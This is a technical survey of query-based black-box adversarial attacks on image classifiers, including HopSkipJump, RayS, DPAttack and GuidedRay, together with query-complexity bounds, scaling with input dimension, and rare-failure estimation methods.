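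### Finding the boundary

For an untargeted attack, the searcher can blend increasing amounts of random noise into the original image until the label changes. For a targeted attack, the searcher can use any image that the model assigns to the target class. In the linear example, the searcher can follow a random line far in both directions, and one end will almost always be a failure.

The label must change somewhere between this failure and the original input. A binary search queries the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. After 18 queries, it has located a boundary to within 1/262,144 of the starting distance.

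In the linear example, this boundary point is typically 82r from the original, far outside the budget of 2r. It is still a useful place to take measurements. Half of all small perturbations around it change the label, so each query shows which side of the boundary a direction leads to.

### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced the Boundary Attack in 2018. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) describes it as a form of rejection sampling. Each step proposes a random change that brings the image closer to the original, and the attack keeps the change only if the model still gives the wrong label.

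In the linear example, this walk slows down because the steps it can take towards the original shrink as it gets closer. Suppose a proposal combines a random step of length s with a step of length t straight towards the original. From a boundary point at distance D, the step towards the original moves the image tr/D towards the correct side of the boundary. The random step typically moves it s/√d one way or the other, so the image often stays misclassified only if t is no more than about sD/(r√d). At D = 82r, t can be 1.5 times s, but at D = 2r it can be only s/28.

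The Boundary Attack also makes no use of rejected proposals, even though each one shows that its direction leads back across the boundary.

### HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump, the attack that Chen and colleagues proposed, uses rejected and accepted perturbations alike to estimate the gradient. If D is the current distance from the original, round t of the l2 version works as follows:

1. Run a binary search between the current failure and the original, stopping when the remaining interval is a fraction d^(−3/2) of the line. This takes 18 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 26 for a 224 by 224 colour image.
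2. From the boundary point, query 100√t random probes, each of length D/d. Score a probe +1 if the model misclassifies it and −1 if not. Subtract the average score from each, multiply by the probe's direction, and add up the results.
3. Move a distance D/√t in the estimated direction, halving this step until the model misclassifies the new point. Then return to step 1.

Step 3 moves the image deeper into the wrong class and can take it further from the original. But it also aligns the line between the image and the original more closely with the gradient direction, so the next binary search should end closer to the original than the last one did.

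The probes have to be short because the boundary may curve. For a smooth loss, Chen and colleagues prove that the average estimate has an alignment with the true gradient of at least

1 − 9M²δ²d²/(8‖g‖²),

where δ is the probe length, g is the gradient and M limits how fast the gradient changes. Keeping this bound useful in high dimensions requires δ to shrink in proportion to 1/d.

This can make the probes extremely small. For a 224 by 224 image at a distance of 49 from the original, the formula changes each value by about 0.0002 of a brightness level. Rounding to 8 bits would erase such probes, but longer ones increase the error from curvature.

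Chen and colleagues also prove that the method converges when it uses exact gradients and steps of size D/t^q, with q strictly between ½ and 1. It converges to a point where the line from the original input meets the boundary at a right angle, which may not be the nearest failure. The theorem doesn't cover gradients estimated from labels, and the attack uses q = ½, which the proof excludes.

### What one-bit answers cost

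Suppose the searcher is exactly on the flat boundary of the linear example and tries B perpendicular directions u₁ to u_B, each of length 1. The label reveals the sign sᵢ of w·uᵢ but not its size, so the estimate gives every direction the same weight:

ŵ = s₁u₁ + … + s_Bu_B.

This vector has length √B. Its product with w is the sum of the B sizes |w·uᵢ|, which average √(2/(πd)). Dividing the sum by the length gives an alignment of about

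√(2B/(πd)).

Exact scores would give an alignment of √(B/d), so a searcher who sees only labels needs π/2, or about 1.57, times as many directions to match it. SimBA has the same alignment formula as the label-only search because it also moves equally far along every direction it tries.

At R = 2r, the alignment has to reach one half, which takes πd/8 = 1,206 directions. Because the boundary is flat, the searcher can start at the original image and query the point a distance 2r along the estimated direction. Finding a first failure takes one or two queries, the binary search takes 18, and the final check takes one more.

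| Length R | Total queries with exact scores | Label-only probes | Total queries with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2r | 770 | 1,206 | about 1,227 |
| 5r | 125 | 193 | about 214 |
| 10r | 33 | 48 | about 69 |
| 23.8r | 7 | 9 | about 30 |

Locating the boundary adds less than 2 per cent to the total at R = 2r, but accounts for most of it at R = 23.8r.

HopSkipJump draws its probes independently, which gives an alignment of about √(B/(B + πd/2)) and raises the number of probes required at R = 2r to about 1,608. Even so, probing at the boundary needs only about 11,000 trials to reach an alignment of 0.84, whereas averaging random failures found from the original image needed about 100,000.

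These figures assume that the binary search ends very close to the boundary. A probe of length δ typically moves δ/√d towards or away from the boundary. If the search stops δ/√d from the boundary, on the misclassified side, only 16 per cent of probes cross back, and the estimate needs about 1.45 times as many probes. At twice that distance it needs about 5 times as many, and at three times the distance about 44 times as many.

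HopSkipJump's settings keep this error to at most one such distance when the boundary is flat. Subtracting the average score also helps by lowering the factor from about 2.7 to 1.45.

### Distances reached on real networks

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack and Opt. Opt looks for the direction in which the boundary is closest, using a binary search to measure the distance along each direction it tries. The table gives the median l2 distance from the original image, for 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet.

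| Network and goal | Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, any wrong label | 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
| | 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| | 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, any wrong label | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, one chosen label | 1,000 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
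| | 5,000 | 82.91 | 71.83 | 38.79 |
| | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

In the untargeted tests, HopSkipJump's lead is largest at 5,000 queries, when the Boundary Attack has made little progress. By 20,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack's images are within about twice HopSkipJump's distance from the originals. Requiring a specific target label makes the search much harder for all three methods, partly because it starts from an arbitrary image of the target class.

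The linear formula roughly fits the untargeted CIFAR-10 results. In 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump completes about five rounds and uses about 840 probes. With r set to 0.12 to fit the last distance, the formula predicts distances of 0.31 after 1,000 queries and 0.17 after 5,000. The measured distances are longer, especially early on, as one would expect if the gradient changes while the search is still far from the original.

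Masking a model's gradients offers little protection against label-only attacks, because they never use those gradients. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, with perturbations limited to an l-infinity distance of 0.3, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0 per cent of images using 50,000 queries, compared with 7.4 per cent for an iterated gradient attack.

### Searching without a gradient estimate

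SurFree (2021) searches one plane at a time for a closer boundary point. Each plane contains the original input, the current boundary point and a random new direction. On a flat boundary, finding the closest boundary point in the plane adds about 1/d to the squared alignment, as much as an exact score measurement would.

In the linear example, about 768 perpendicular directions would be enough, but SurFree needs several queries for each. At more than 1.6 queries per direction, its total would exceed the 1,206 perpendicular probes. Its likely advantage is that it can improve the image after a few queries, while HopSkipJump uses 100 for its first estimate.

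RayS (2020) is designed for l-infinity limits and considers only directions whose entries are each +1 or −1. It starts with the direction that is +1 in every entry and uses binary search to find the distance to the boundary. It then flips the signs in one block of the image at a time, keeps each flip that shortens this distance, and moves on to smaller blocks.

RayS is close to SignHunter but uses the distance to the boundary instead of the score. For a linear classifier, a direction that raises the loss faster also reaches the boundary sooner, so both methods keep the same flips. With equal weights and random signs, RayS therefore also needs about 2,047 flips at R = 2r, plus the queries for its binary searches. A single query at the current distance is enough to reject a bad flip, but measuring how much a good flip shortens the distance takes several.

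RayS does much better when neighbouring gradient entries share a sign. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested untargeted attacks on DenseNet-121, an ImageNet network, with an l-infinity limit of 0.03. Within 1,000 queries, RayS fooled the network on 67.6 per cent of images and HopSkipJump on 12.6 per cent.

QEBA keeps HopSkipJump's gradient estimate but draws the probes from a smaller subspace, such as low-frequency patterns. If the subspace has m dimensions and contains a share s of the gradient's squared length, the number of perpendicular probes becomes

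(π/2)(m/s)(r/R)².

With 192 low-frequency directions containing half of the squared length, the linear example needs about 151 probes instead of 1,206.

### A better starting direction

The methods above start from noise, another image or a uniform shift, none of which uses much knowledge of the model's weaknesses. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes DPAttack, which uses the frequencies in the image to choose where to start.

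One method divides the image into small blocks, applies a cosine transform to each, and measures how much each frequency's coefficient varies from block to block. It then draws random noise with the same variances, transforms the noise back into an image, and keeps only the signs. Generating this direction requires no queries. On ResNet-50, the median l-infinity distance to the boundary was 0.069 along this direction, compared with 0.318 for uniform noise and 0.533 for RayS's uniform shift.

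The idea is that networks are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in clean images. The evidence is mixed. In the brightness channel, which matters most, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 for a vision transformer and 0.70 for an adversarially trained network, but only 0.03 for ResNet-50. The start still worked well on ResNet-50, so this correlation can't fully explain why it works.

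After choosing a starting direction, DPAttack flips signs in groups, as RayS does. Fixed blocks can cut across areas where the starting direction has a single sign, so DPAttack builds its groups from runs of equal signs. On ImageNet, this leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 units to search, depending on the block size, instead of 150,528 separate values.

Liu and colleagues interpret this kind of search as recovering the signs of the gradient, which are all that an FGSM step needs. Their first theorem bounds how many random sign vectors a searcher must draw before one is well aligned with the gradient. For a 50% chance of reaching an alignment of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the theorem gives about 1.5 × 10¹³ draws, while the exact formula for random directions gives about 50 million. Neither number applies to RayS, because it uses the results of its earlier steps to choose new directions instead of drawing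 them independently.

A second theorem covers the block search itself. It assumes a smooth loss, a locally flat boundary and a search that picks nearly the best block in each round, and it shows that the final direction then aligns with the gradient signs. Even with no selection errors, the guaranteed alignment with the sign vector is only about 0.2 for a CIFAR-10 image if the gradient entries resemble draws from a normal distribution.

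The measured results are stronger than the theory. The table shows the percentage of 200 ImageNet images on which each attack fooled ResNet-50 within an l-infinity limit of 0.05. ADBA is a variant of RayS that compares two flips directly, which avoids most of the binary searches.

| Query limit | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 55.0 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 49.5 | 66.0 |
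| 500 | 20.5 | 70.5 | 87.5 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 20.5 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 97.5 |
| 5,000 | 21.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The HopSkipJump figures look too low. In their own tests, Chen and colleagues reached a median l-infinity distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on a ResNet-50, so well over half of the images should count as successes at a limit of 0.05. Yuan and colleagues also found low success rates for HopSkipJump, and neither paper explains the difference. The comparison with RayS and ADBA is probably more reliable.

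With a limit of 3,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on every image, with a mean of 180 queries and a median of 39. The Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, needed a mean of 73 and a median of 11 on a ResNet-50 with the same perturbation limit. The images differed, but hiding the scores seems to have only about tripled the number of queries needed.

On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, these three attacks succeeded about half as often. With 1,000 queries, the better version of DPAttack fooled the network on 50.5 per cent of images, compared with 45.0 per cent for ADBA and 44.5 per cent for RayS.

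### Screening directions for a targeted attack

A targeted search has to find a direction that reaches one particular class. Yuan and colleagues scanned 200 distances along each of 5,000 directions on ImageNet. Directions taken from the signs of the difference between the original image and an image of the target class reached that class 10.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent when the second image came from some other class.

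The GuidedRay attack makes copies of a target-class image by adding noise, rotating, cropping or changing the colours. It turns each copy into a direction of plus and minus signs, then uses one query to test a point in that direction from the image being attacked, at the same Euclidean distance as the copy. If the model returns the target class, GuidedRay accepts the direction and refines it with RayS's search. If not, it tries another copy, even though the rejected direction might have worked at a different distance.

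Variety matters because similar directions tend to fail together. Yuan and colleagues compared sets of 200 directions on CIFAR-10. In the least varied sets, 38 per cent of directions reached the target class, compared with 40 per cent in the most varied. Yet the chance that a set contained at least one successful direction rose from 73 to 98 per cent. If the directions had been independent, a set of 200 would almost never have failed completely.

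The reported success of the one-query test is harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues state that the test accepted 47.2 per cent of directions on ImageNet, but in their full scan only 10.1 per cent reached the target at any distance. The acceptance rate may count only directions already known to work, or the two tests may have treated pixel limits differently.

The table gives the percentage of targeted attacks that succeeded on 1,000 images per data set. The l-infinity limit was 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and a very generous 0.2, or 51 brightness levels, for ImageNet. Bounce is a 2024 attack that uses the geometry of the boundary. All the attacks except RayS received the same target-class image.

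| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 5,000 | ImageNet, 1,000 | ImageNet, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 8.7 | 51.8 | 18.3 | 35.5 |
| Bounce | 10.8 | 69.5 | 15.6 | 29.0 |
| RayS | 14.1 | 38.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GuidedRay | 31.3 | 81.0 | 24.6 | 40.2 |

Finding a first direction remained the main obstacle on ImageNet. With one target image and 10,000 queries, GuidedRay found a working direction for 42 per cent of the originals, taking about 1,100 queries on average when it succeeded. With 30 target images instead of one, its success rate at 5,000 queries rose from 40.2 to 77.4 per cent.

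### Better starts or better sampling?

These gains might come entirely from the starting points, in which case the newer attacks would give little evidence about how to choose later directions. Liu and colleagues tested this by combining several starts with two ways of grouping the signs. The table gives the success rate after 500 queries on a vision transformer and on an adversarially trained WideResNet-50. The "combined" start is either DPAttack's frequency-based direction or one based on coloured squares, whichever is closer to the boundary.

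| Start | Transformer, fixed blocks | Transformer, sign runs | Robust network, fixed blocks | Robust network, sign runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 52.5 | 70.5 | 16.5 | 42.0 |
| Another image | 76.5 | 76.0 | 36.5 | 43.0 |
| +1 everywhere | 75.5 | 75.5 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Combined | 77.0 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

The new start alone gained 1.5 points on the transformer and lost 8 on the robust network, compared with a uniform shift and fixed blocks. Grouping by sign runs made no difference with a uniform shift, because a uniform shift has only one run. Using both the new start and grouping by sign runs gained 10 points on the transformer and 5.5 on the robust network. With 200 images, each rate has a standard error of about three points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

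The start matters most when queries are scarce. On the transformer, replacing sign runs with fixed blocks changed DPAttack's success rate by at most 2.5 points up to 100 queries, but lowered it by 11 points at 300. The gap narrowed to 5 points at 1,000.

The starting direction accounts for more of GuidedRay's gain. Giving RayS the target-class direction helped only modestly on CIFAR-100, so most of the gain came from generating and screening many directions. When Yuan and colleagues kept this start but replaced RayS's search with random block flips, success on CIFAR-10 fell from 31.3 to 14.9 per cent at 1,000 queries and from 81.0 to 69.5 per cent at 5,000. This version still beat the original RayS at both query limits, though only barely at 1,000.

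GuidedRay's start helped much less in untargeted attacks, where a first failure is easy to find. At 1,000 queries, it raised RayS's success rate from 23.0 to 28.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet both attacks reached 67.6 per cent.

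## How does the cost grow with input dimension?

The table applies the formulas for the linear example, with R = 2r, to an MNIST digit (28 by 28 grey pixels), a CIFAR-10 image and a 224 by 224 colour image. The gradient row counts forward and backward passes, and the other rows count queries.

| Strategy | d = 784 | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, average | 3 × 10⁵⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁹³ | 10⁹⁴⁰⁶ |
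| True gradient | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient estimated from scores | 198 | 770 | 37,634 |
| Random search, one direction at a time (SimBA) | about 462 | about 1,810 | about 88,700 |
| Labels only, probing at the boundary | about 326 | about 1,227 | about 59,100 |

Adding 16 input values multiplies the average number of random trials by ten but adds only four directions to the score-based estimate. Doubling d(r/R)² roughly doubles the computation needed for the last three methods in the table, but roughly squares the average number of random trials.

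SimBA needs more queries than the label-only search, even though it uses the scores, because whenever a step fails it makes a second query to try the opposite step. The gradient method always takes three passes, but each pass through a convolutional network takes roughly 49 times as much computation on the largest image as on a CIFAR-10 image.

### Does the budget grow with the image?

The table assumes that r/R is the same at every size. A fixed l2 budget allows a smaller change per value as the image grows. An l2 length of 1.74 allows a change of 8 brightness levels to every value of a CIFAR-10 image, but only about 1.1 levels to every value of a 224 by 224 image.

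Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, instead fix the typical change per value. A fixed change of ε per value has an lp norm of

ε · d^(1/p),

so the l2 budget grows as √d. They argue that this could correspond to a constant threshold of human perception.

How the number of samples grows with image size depends on how the boundary distance changes. If R grows as √d and r stays the same, d cancels out of d(r/R)². The square root of d is seven times as large for a 224 by 224 image as for a CIFAR-10 image, so R rises from 2r to 14r, and the score-based estimate needs 768 directions at both sizes. Random sampling would take fewer trials on the larger image than on the smaller one, but still about 10¹⁶⁹. If r also grows as √d, the ratio stays fixed and the figures in the table apply.

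### A task with a constant boundary distance

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) constructs a task in which r is the same at every image size. Each square image contains one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount *a* if the line is vertical, and darker by the same amount if it is horizontal. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by adding up all the pixels, without detecting the line's direction. Its boundary lies at a distance of *a*√d from every image, so setting *a* = 0.1/√d keeps that distance at 0.1.

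For a failure rate of 1 per cent at d = 2,500, their theorem guarantees that random noise must be at least 15 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation, and the cap formula gives about 21 times. The change per pixel in the smallest adversarial perturbation falls from about 5 brightness levels at d = 25 to half a level at d = 2,500.

The distance stays constant only because a shrinks as the image grows. If a were fixed, the distance would grow as √d. The distance also depends on the classifier. Fawzi and colleagues give a quadratic classifier for 2 by 2 images that detects the line's direction, and its boundary is 0.71 away for any a.

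The linear classifier's gradient points in the direction that brightens every pixel equally, whatever the image size. Its effective dimension is therefore one, and a search that starts by brightening or darkening the whole image needs only one or two queries.

### Enlarging images by copying pixels

Copying pixels increases d without adding information. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, replaced each pixel of the MNIST digits with a b by b block of identical pixels. They proved that fooling every possible classifier on the enlarged digits takes perturbations b times as long as on the originals. A classifier can average each block and then classify the resulting small image. Averaging shortens any perturbation by a factor of at least b, so the boundary is b times as far away. Since d grows by a factor of b², the best achievable r grows as √d.

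Shafahi and colleagues found that ordinary networks became much easier to fool as the digit images got larger. For adversarially trained networks, the perturbation needed doubled when the images went from 28 to 56 pixels per side and doubled again at 112, as the theorem predicts. They attribute the ordinary networks' greater vulnerability to the training process rather than to the dimension itself.

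The linear example shows how training can matter this much. Suppose we enlarge CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 224 pixels per side by copying each pixel into a 7 by 7 block. One classifier averages each block before applying w, which puts its boundary at distance 7r. Another applies w to only the top-left pixel of each block, so its boundary stays at distance r. The two classifiers give identical outputs on every enlarged image, so they have the same accuracy.

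With R = 14r, attacking the second classifier takes 768 directions. Attacking the averaging classifier takes 37,632 in the full space, but only 768 if the searcher changes each block as a unit, because the classifier's whole gradient lies in the 3,072 dimensions of the original image. The effective dimension is therefore still 3,072, even though the input has 49 times as many pixels.

When training images are made by copying pixels into blocks, the copies within a block never differ, so training does not teach the network to ignore such differences. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that networks are already sensitive to them at initialisation. Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, d, which makes the gradient entries about 1/√d in size. The gradient's l2 length then does not depend on d, while the sum of its absolute entries grows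 as √d. To a first approximation, r stays constant and the change needed per value falls as 1/√d. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued for growth in proportion to d, but their argument did not account for weights that shrink as the number of inputs rises.

The proof covers untrained ReLU networks without residual connections. To test whether the pattern holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. The sum of absolute gradient entries still grew as √d, and the networks became more vulnerable as image size increased, though their accuracy did not change. Stronger adversarial training weakened the effect and eventually removed it, at about the strength where accuracy began to fall.

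A linear classifier may avoid the problem without adversarial training. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) reports a test on handwritten 3s and 7s enlarged to 200 by 200 pixels. The number of dimensions rose more than 50-fold, but the adversarial changes were no more visible. Common fitting methods build a linear classifier's weights from the training images, which probably gives neighbouring copies of a pixel similar weights.

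Dimension also doesn't explain why networks trained on some data sets are easier to fool than others. Shafahi and colleagues compared MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072, and found that the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 images.

### Real images at several resolutions

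Real high-resolution images contain detail that copying cannot add. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and trained separate networks at each size. The images were photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated images that the network had to match to their generators. For each of 192 networks, they used a gradient attack to estimate the mean squared change per input value needed to fool the network on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly.

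For the most robust network at each size, this squared change fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 as images grew from 64 to 400 pixels per side. If the l2 distance r had stayed constant, the squared change would have fallen 39-fold, because d rose 39-fold. So r grew, but by much less than √d.

The table gives some of their results as l2 distances, calculated by multiplying the mean squared change by d and taking the square root. The last two columns show the number of directions a score-based search would need at 400 pixels divided by the number at 64, as predicted by d(r/R)².

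| Network | l2 distance, 64 pixels | l2 distance, 400 pixels | Directions, fixed change per value | Directions, fixed l2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, ordinary MobileNet | 0.39 | 0.46 | × 1.4 | × 55 |
| Food, ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.41 | 0.91 | × 5 | × 194 |
| Food, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 1.97 | 5.22 | × 7 | × 274 |
| Generator, ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.29 | 0.16 | × 0.3 | × 12 |

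The choice of budget changes these predictions by a factor of 39, far more than the choice of network does. The predictions assume a flat boundary and a search that starts with no knowledge of the gradient, so an attack that exploits smoothness could scale better.

Targeted attacks needed a larger squared change than untargeted ones. Averaged over target classes, the change was 3.6 times as large for the food images at 64 pixels and 2.6 times as large at 400. The linear formula predicts the same factors for the number of directions. The gap also narrowed with more pixels for the seeds, but not consistently for the generated images.

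Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether high-dimensional geometry, the images or the networks cause the trend. One geometric explanation, a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, looks weaker after their measurements. It covers any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the space of possible images. With a correction that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made, the theorem states that a random image from the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within distance ε with probability at least

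1 − U exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the peak density of the class, relative to images spread evenly over the whole space. If U = 1, this is 99.3 per cent at ε = 1 in any dimension. But once U exceeds about 145, the bound at ε = 1 is below zero and guarantees nothing. For the seed images at 64 pixels, a rough estimate from the volume each class occupies puts U above e to the power 22,000.

### Query counts at different resolutions

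Few studies directly measure how the number of queries needed changes with image resolution. *GreedyPixel* (2025) tests its own black-box attack, which changes pixels one at a time and uses about eight queries for each. With a limit of 4 brightness levels and unlimited queries, its success rate approached 100 per cent as resolution rose, but it needed more queries. Under a fixed query limit, it succeeded less often on larger images. At eight queries per pixel, 100,000 queries cover only about 12,500 pixels, a quarter of a 224 by 224 image.

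Older tests also suggest that models are easier to fool on larger images, but that searching those images takes more queries. *BlackboxBench* found that attacks with a fixed limit on the change to each input value succeeded less often on smaller ImageNet images. *AutoZOOM* (2018) reports that searching a compressed space cut the mean number of queries to a first success by 35 to 40 per cent on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and by at least 95 per cent on ImageNet. The reduction may be larger on ImageNet because more of its dimensions are redundant.

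No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare several attacks on the same images at different resolutions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used only gradient attacks and did not report query counts. Godfrey and colleagues measured a scaling law for control over part of an image, not for changes in image size.

### How few queries could be enough?

In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) ask how many label queries an attacker needs to cause at least half as many errors as an attacker who knows the model completely. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the learning algorithm, but not the training set. After the last query, the attacker must commit to a perturbation for every possible input.

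With two classes, each query has two possible answers, so q queries can lead the attacker to at most 2^q different attacks. Suppose that no single attack works against more than a fraction v of the classifiers that training might have produced. To succeed with 99 per cent probability, the attacker then needs

q ≥ log₂(0.99/v).

The same argument applies to a single image in the linear example if w is equally likely to point in any direction. Any one perturbation of length 2r works for a fraction 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁹⁴ of those directions, so a label-only search needs at least 643 queries to succeed even half the time. The method in the first table takes about 1,227, so no label-only method can be twice as fast. At d = 150,528 the minimum is about 31,200. This minimum grows linearly with d because it depends on the logarithm of the number of queries random sampling needs, which grows exponentially.

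For some classifiers, the number of queries needed depends on the amount of training data rather than the dimension. Głuch and Urbanke consider two parallel line segments in a plane, one for each class, and a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point. To come within a fixed fraction of the maximum damage, an attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training points, because each point affects only the nearby boundary. If the boundary is a straight line, two binary searches locate it, however many training points there are.

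Their high-dimensional case uses data on two concentric spheres and a quadratic network, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid. They prove the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to the input dimension d in a simplified model, where the network's errors fill one randomly rotated cap. They conjecture that real quadratic networks are at least as hard to attack. Describing an ellipsoid takes about d² numbers, so they expect on the order of d² queries to be enough.

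Another of their theorems links accuracy to security. It assumes that no input is much more likely than average to be misclassified when the training set is redrawn. One quadratic network with d = 500 had an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, but perturbations of length 0.18 made it misclassify half of all inputs. Even if every input is equally likely to be misclassified, the theorem guarantees only that an attacker needs about 64 queries for this network.

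Attacks on trained image networks can need far fewer than d queries. The Square Attack's median of 11 queries on ResNet-50 does not contradict these bounds, because the attack uses the network's scores, has a generous budget and has to fool the network on only one image at a time. Most importantly, an image network's gradient is more likely to point in some directions than others, so an attacker can learn useful patterns before making the first query.

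## How are failures too rare for random testing found and counted?

An attack can stop at the first failure it finds, so its query count is poor evidence of how often the model fails. Measuring the failure rate p is harder because the estimate must account for every kind of failure that random inputs would produce, including kinds that a search would rarely reach. Plain Monte Carlo is unbiased, meaning its estimates average p over many repetitions, but at p = 10⁻⁶ it needs about 100 million trials for a relative error of 10 per cent. Other samplers can reach the same precision with far fewer trials by steering towards failures and then correcting the estimate for the steering.

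### Importance sampling

The weighting that corrected for picking weak images too often is a simple case of importance sampling. In general, the tester draws each perturbation δ from a proposal distribution with density q instead of the original density f. Each failure counts as f(δ)/q(δ), each pass counts as zero, and the average over all draws estimates the failure probability under f.

In the linear example, suppose the original distribution adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ = r/4.75 to every input value. The failure rate Φ(−r/σ) is then 10⁻⁶. If the tester moves the centre of the noise to the nearest boundary point, a distance r along w, half of all draws fail. A failure with w·δ = u has the weight

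exp(r²/(2σ²) − ru/σ²),

which is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ at the boundary and smaller beyond it.

The average squared contribution of a draw is exp(r²/σ²)Φ(−2r/σ), or 6.39 × 10⁻¹². Dividing by p² and subtracting 1 gives a relative variance of 5.39 per draw. Averaging n draws divides this by n, so a relative error of 10 per cent requires 5.39/0.1², or about 540 draws. At p = 10⁻¹², the same method needs only about 810 draws.

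These counts are independent of the input dimension only because the tester knows exactly where to put the centre. Each weight is a product of one factor per dimension, so small errors in each dimension multiply. With d = 3,072, misplacing the centre by 0.05σ in every input value raises the number of draws from 540 to about 1.4 million. Making the noise 10 per cent wider in every direction multiplies the number by more than 10²⁰. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling for neural networks because it scales poorly with dimension.

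### Failures that the proposal misses

A worse mistake is to overlook a failure region. Suppose the linear example has a second flat boundary at distance r on the opposite side of the image, so that p is 2 × 10⁻⁶. Draws centred on the first boundary cross the second with a probability of about 10⁻²¹. In practice the tester never sees such a draw and reports a rate close to 10⁻⁶, half the true value, with an apparent error of 10 per cent.

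The estimator is still unbiased in theory, because normal noise can reach both boundaries. A draw that crossed the second boundary would have a weight above 5 × 10¹⁴, and these almost impossible draws make up the missing half of the average. The calculated error looks small because the sample contains none of them.

*Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to avoid this for ReLU networks and random forests with normally distributed inputs. The algorithm finds the most probable failure point, then removes the half-space beyond the flat surface that touches the failure region there. It repeats this on the remaining inputs until no failures are left. The sampler then draws from an equal mixture of normal distributions, one centred on each point found. With two opposite boundaries, the mixture again needs about 540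 draws.

They prove that as failures become exponentially rarer, the squared relative error per draw grows no faster than a power of the failure threshold. In a test on a random forest with two inputs, making failures rarer raised the relative error per draw from roughly 2.5 to 5 with their method and from 5 to 40 with a uniform proposal. The number of draws needed for a given precision therefore rose about fourfold with their method and 64-fold with the uniform proposal.

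The guarantee depends on finding every such point. Each search is an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for every ReLU, which can take exponentially long to solve. A large image network may also have too many failure regions to list.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no map of the failures, only a score that rises as the model gets closer to failing. It breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. Webb and colleagues adapted a version that sets its own thresholds:

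1. Draw N perturbations from the original distribution and calculate the loss for each.
2. Set a threshold that the best tenth of them reach. If that threshold would be above zero, where failures begin, use zero instead.
3. Multiply the running estimate of p, which starts at 1, by the fraction of perturbations that reach the threshold.
4. Discard the rest and refill the sample to N by copying survivors at random.
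5. Move each copy by M small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the loss below the threshold or the perturbation outside the allowed region. For a non-uniform distribution, also reject some steps towards less probable perturbations, so that the sample keeps the right distribution.
6. Return to step 2 until the threshold reaches zero.

The random steps in step 5 form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each point depends only on the one before. They turn identical copies into a fresh sample of perturbations whose loss is above the threshold. Each fraction then estimates the conditional probability that the loss reaches the next threshold given that it has reached the current one, and the product of these probabilities is p.

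With p = 10⁻⁶, six levels of 0.1 are enough. If the samples at each level were independent, each fraction would have a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1N), or 9/N, and the product would have about 54/N. A relative error of 10 per cent would then take N = 5,400 samples per level, or 32,400 in total. For the same error with p = 10⁻ᵏ, the total is about 900k².

| Method, linear example | Draws for 10% error, p = 10⁻⁶ | p = 10⁻¹² |
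|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 100 million | 10¹⁴ |
| Multilevel splitting, independent samples | 32,400 | 130,000 |
| Importance sampling, centre on the boundary | 540 | 810 |

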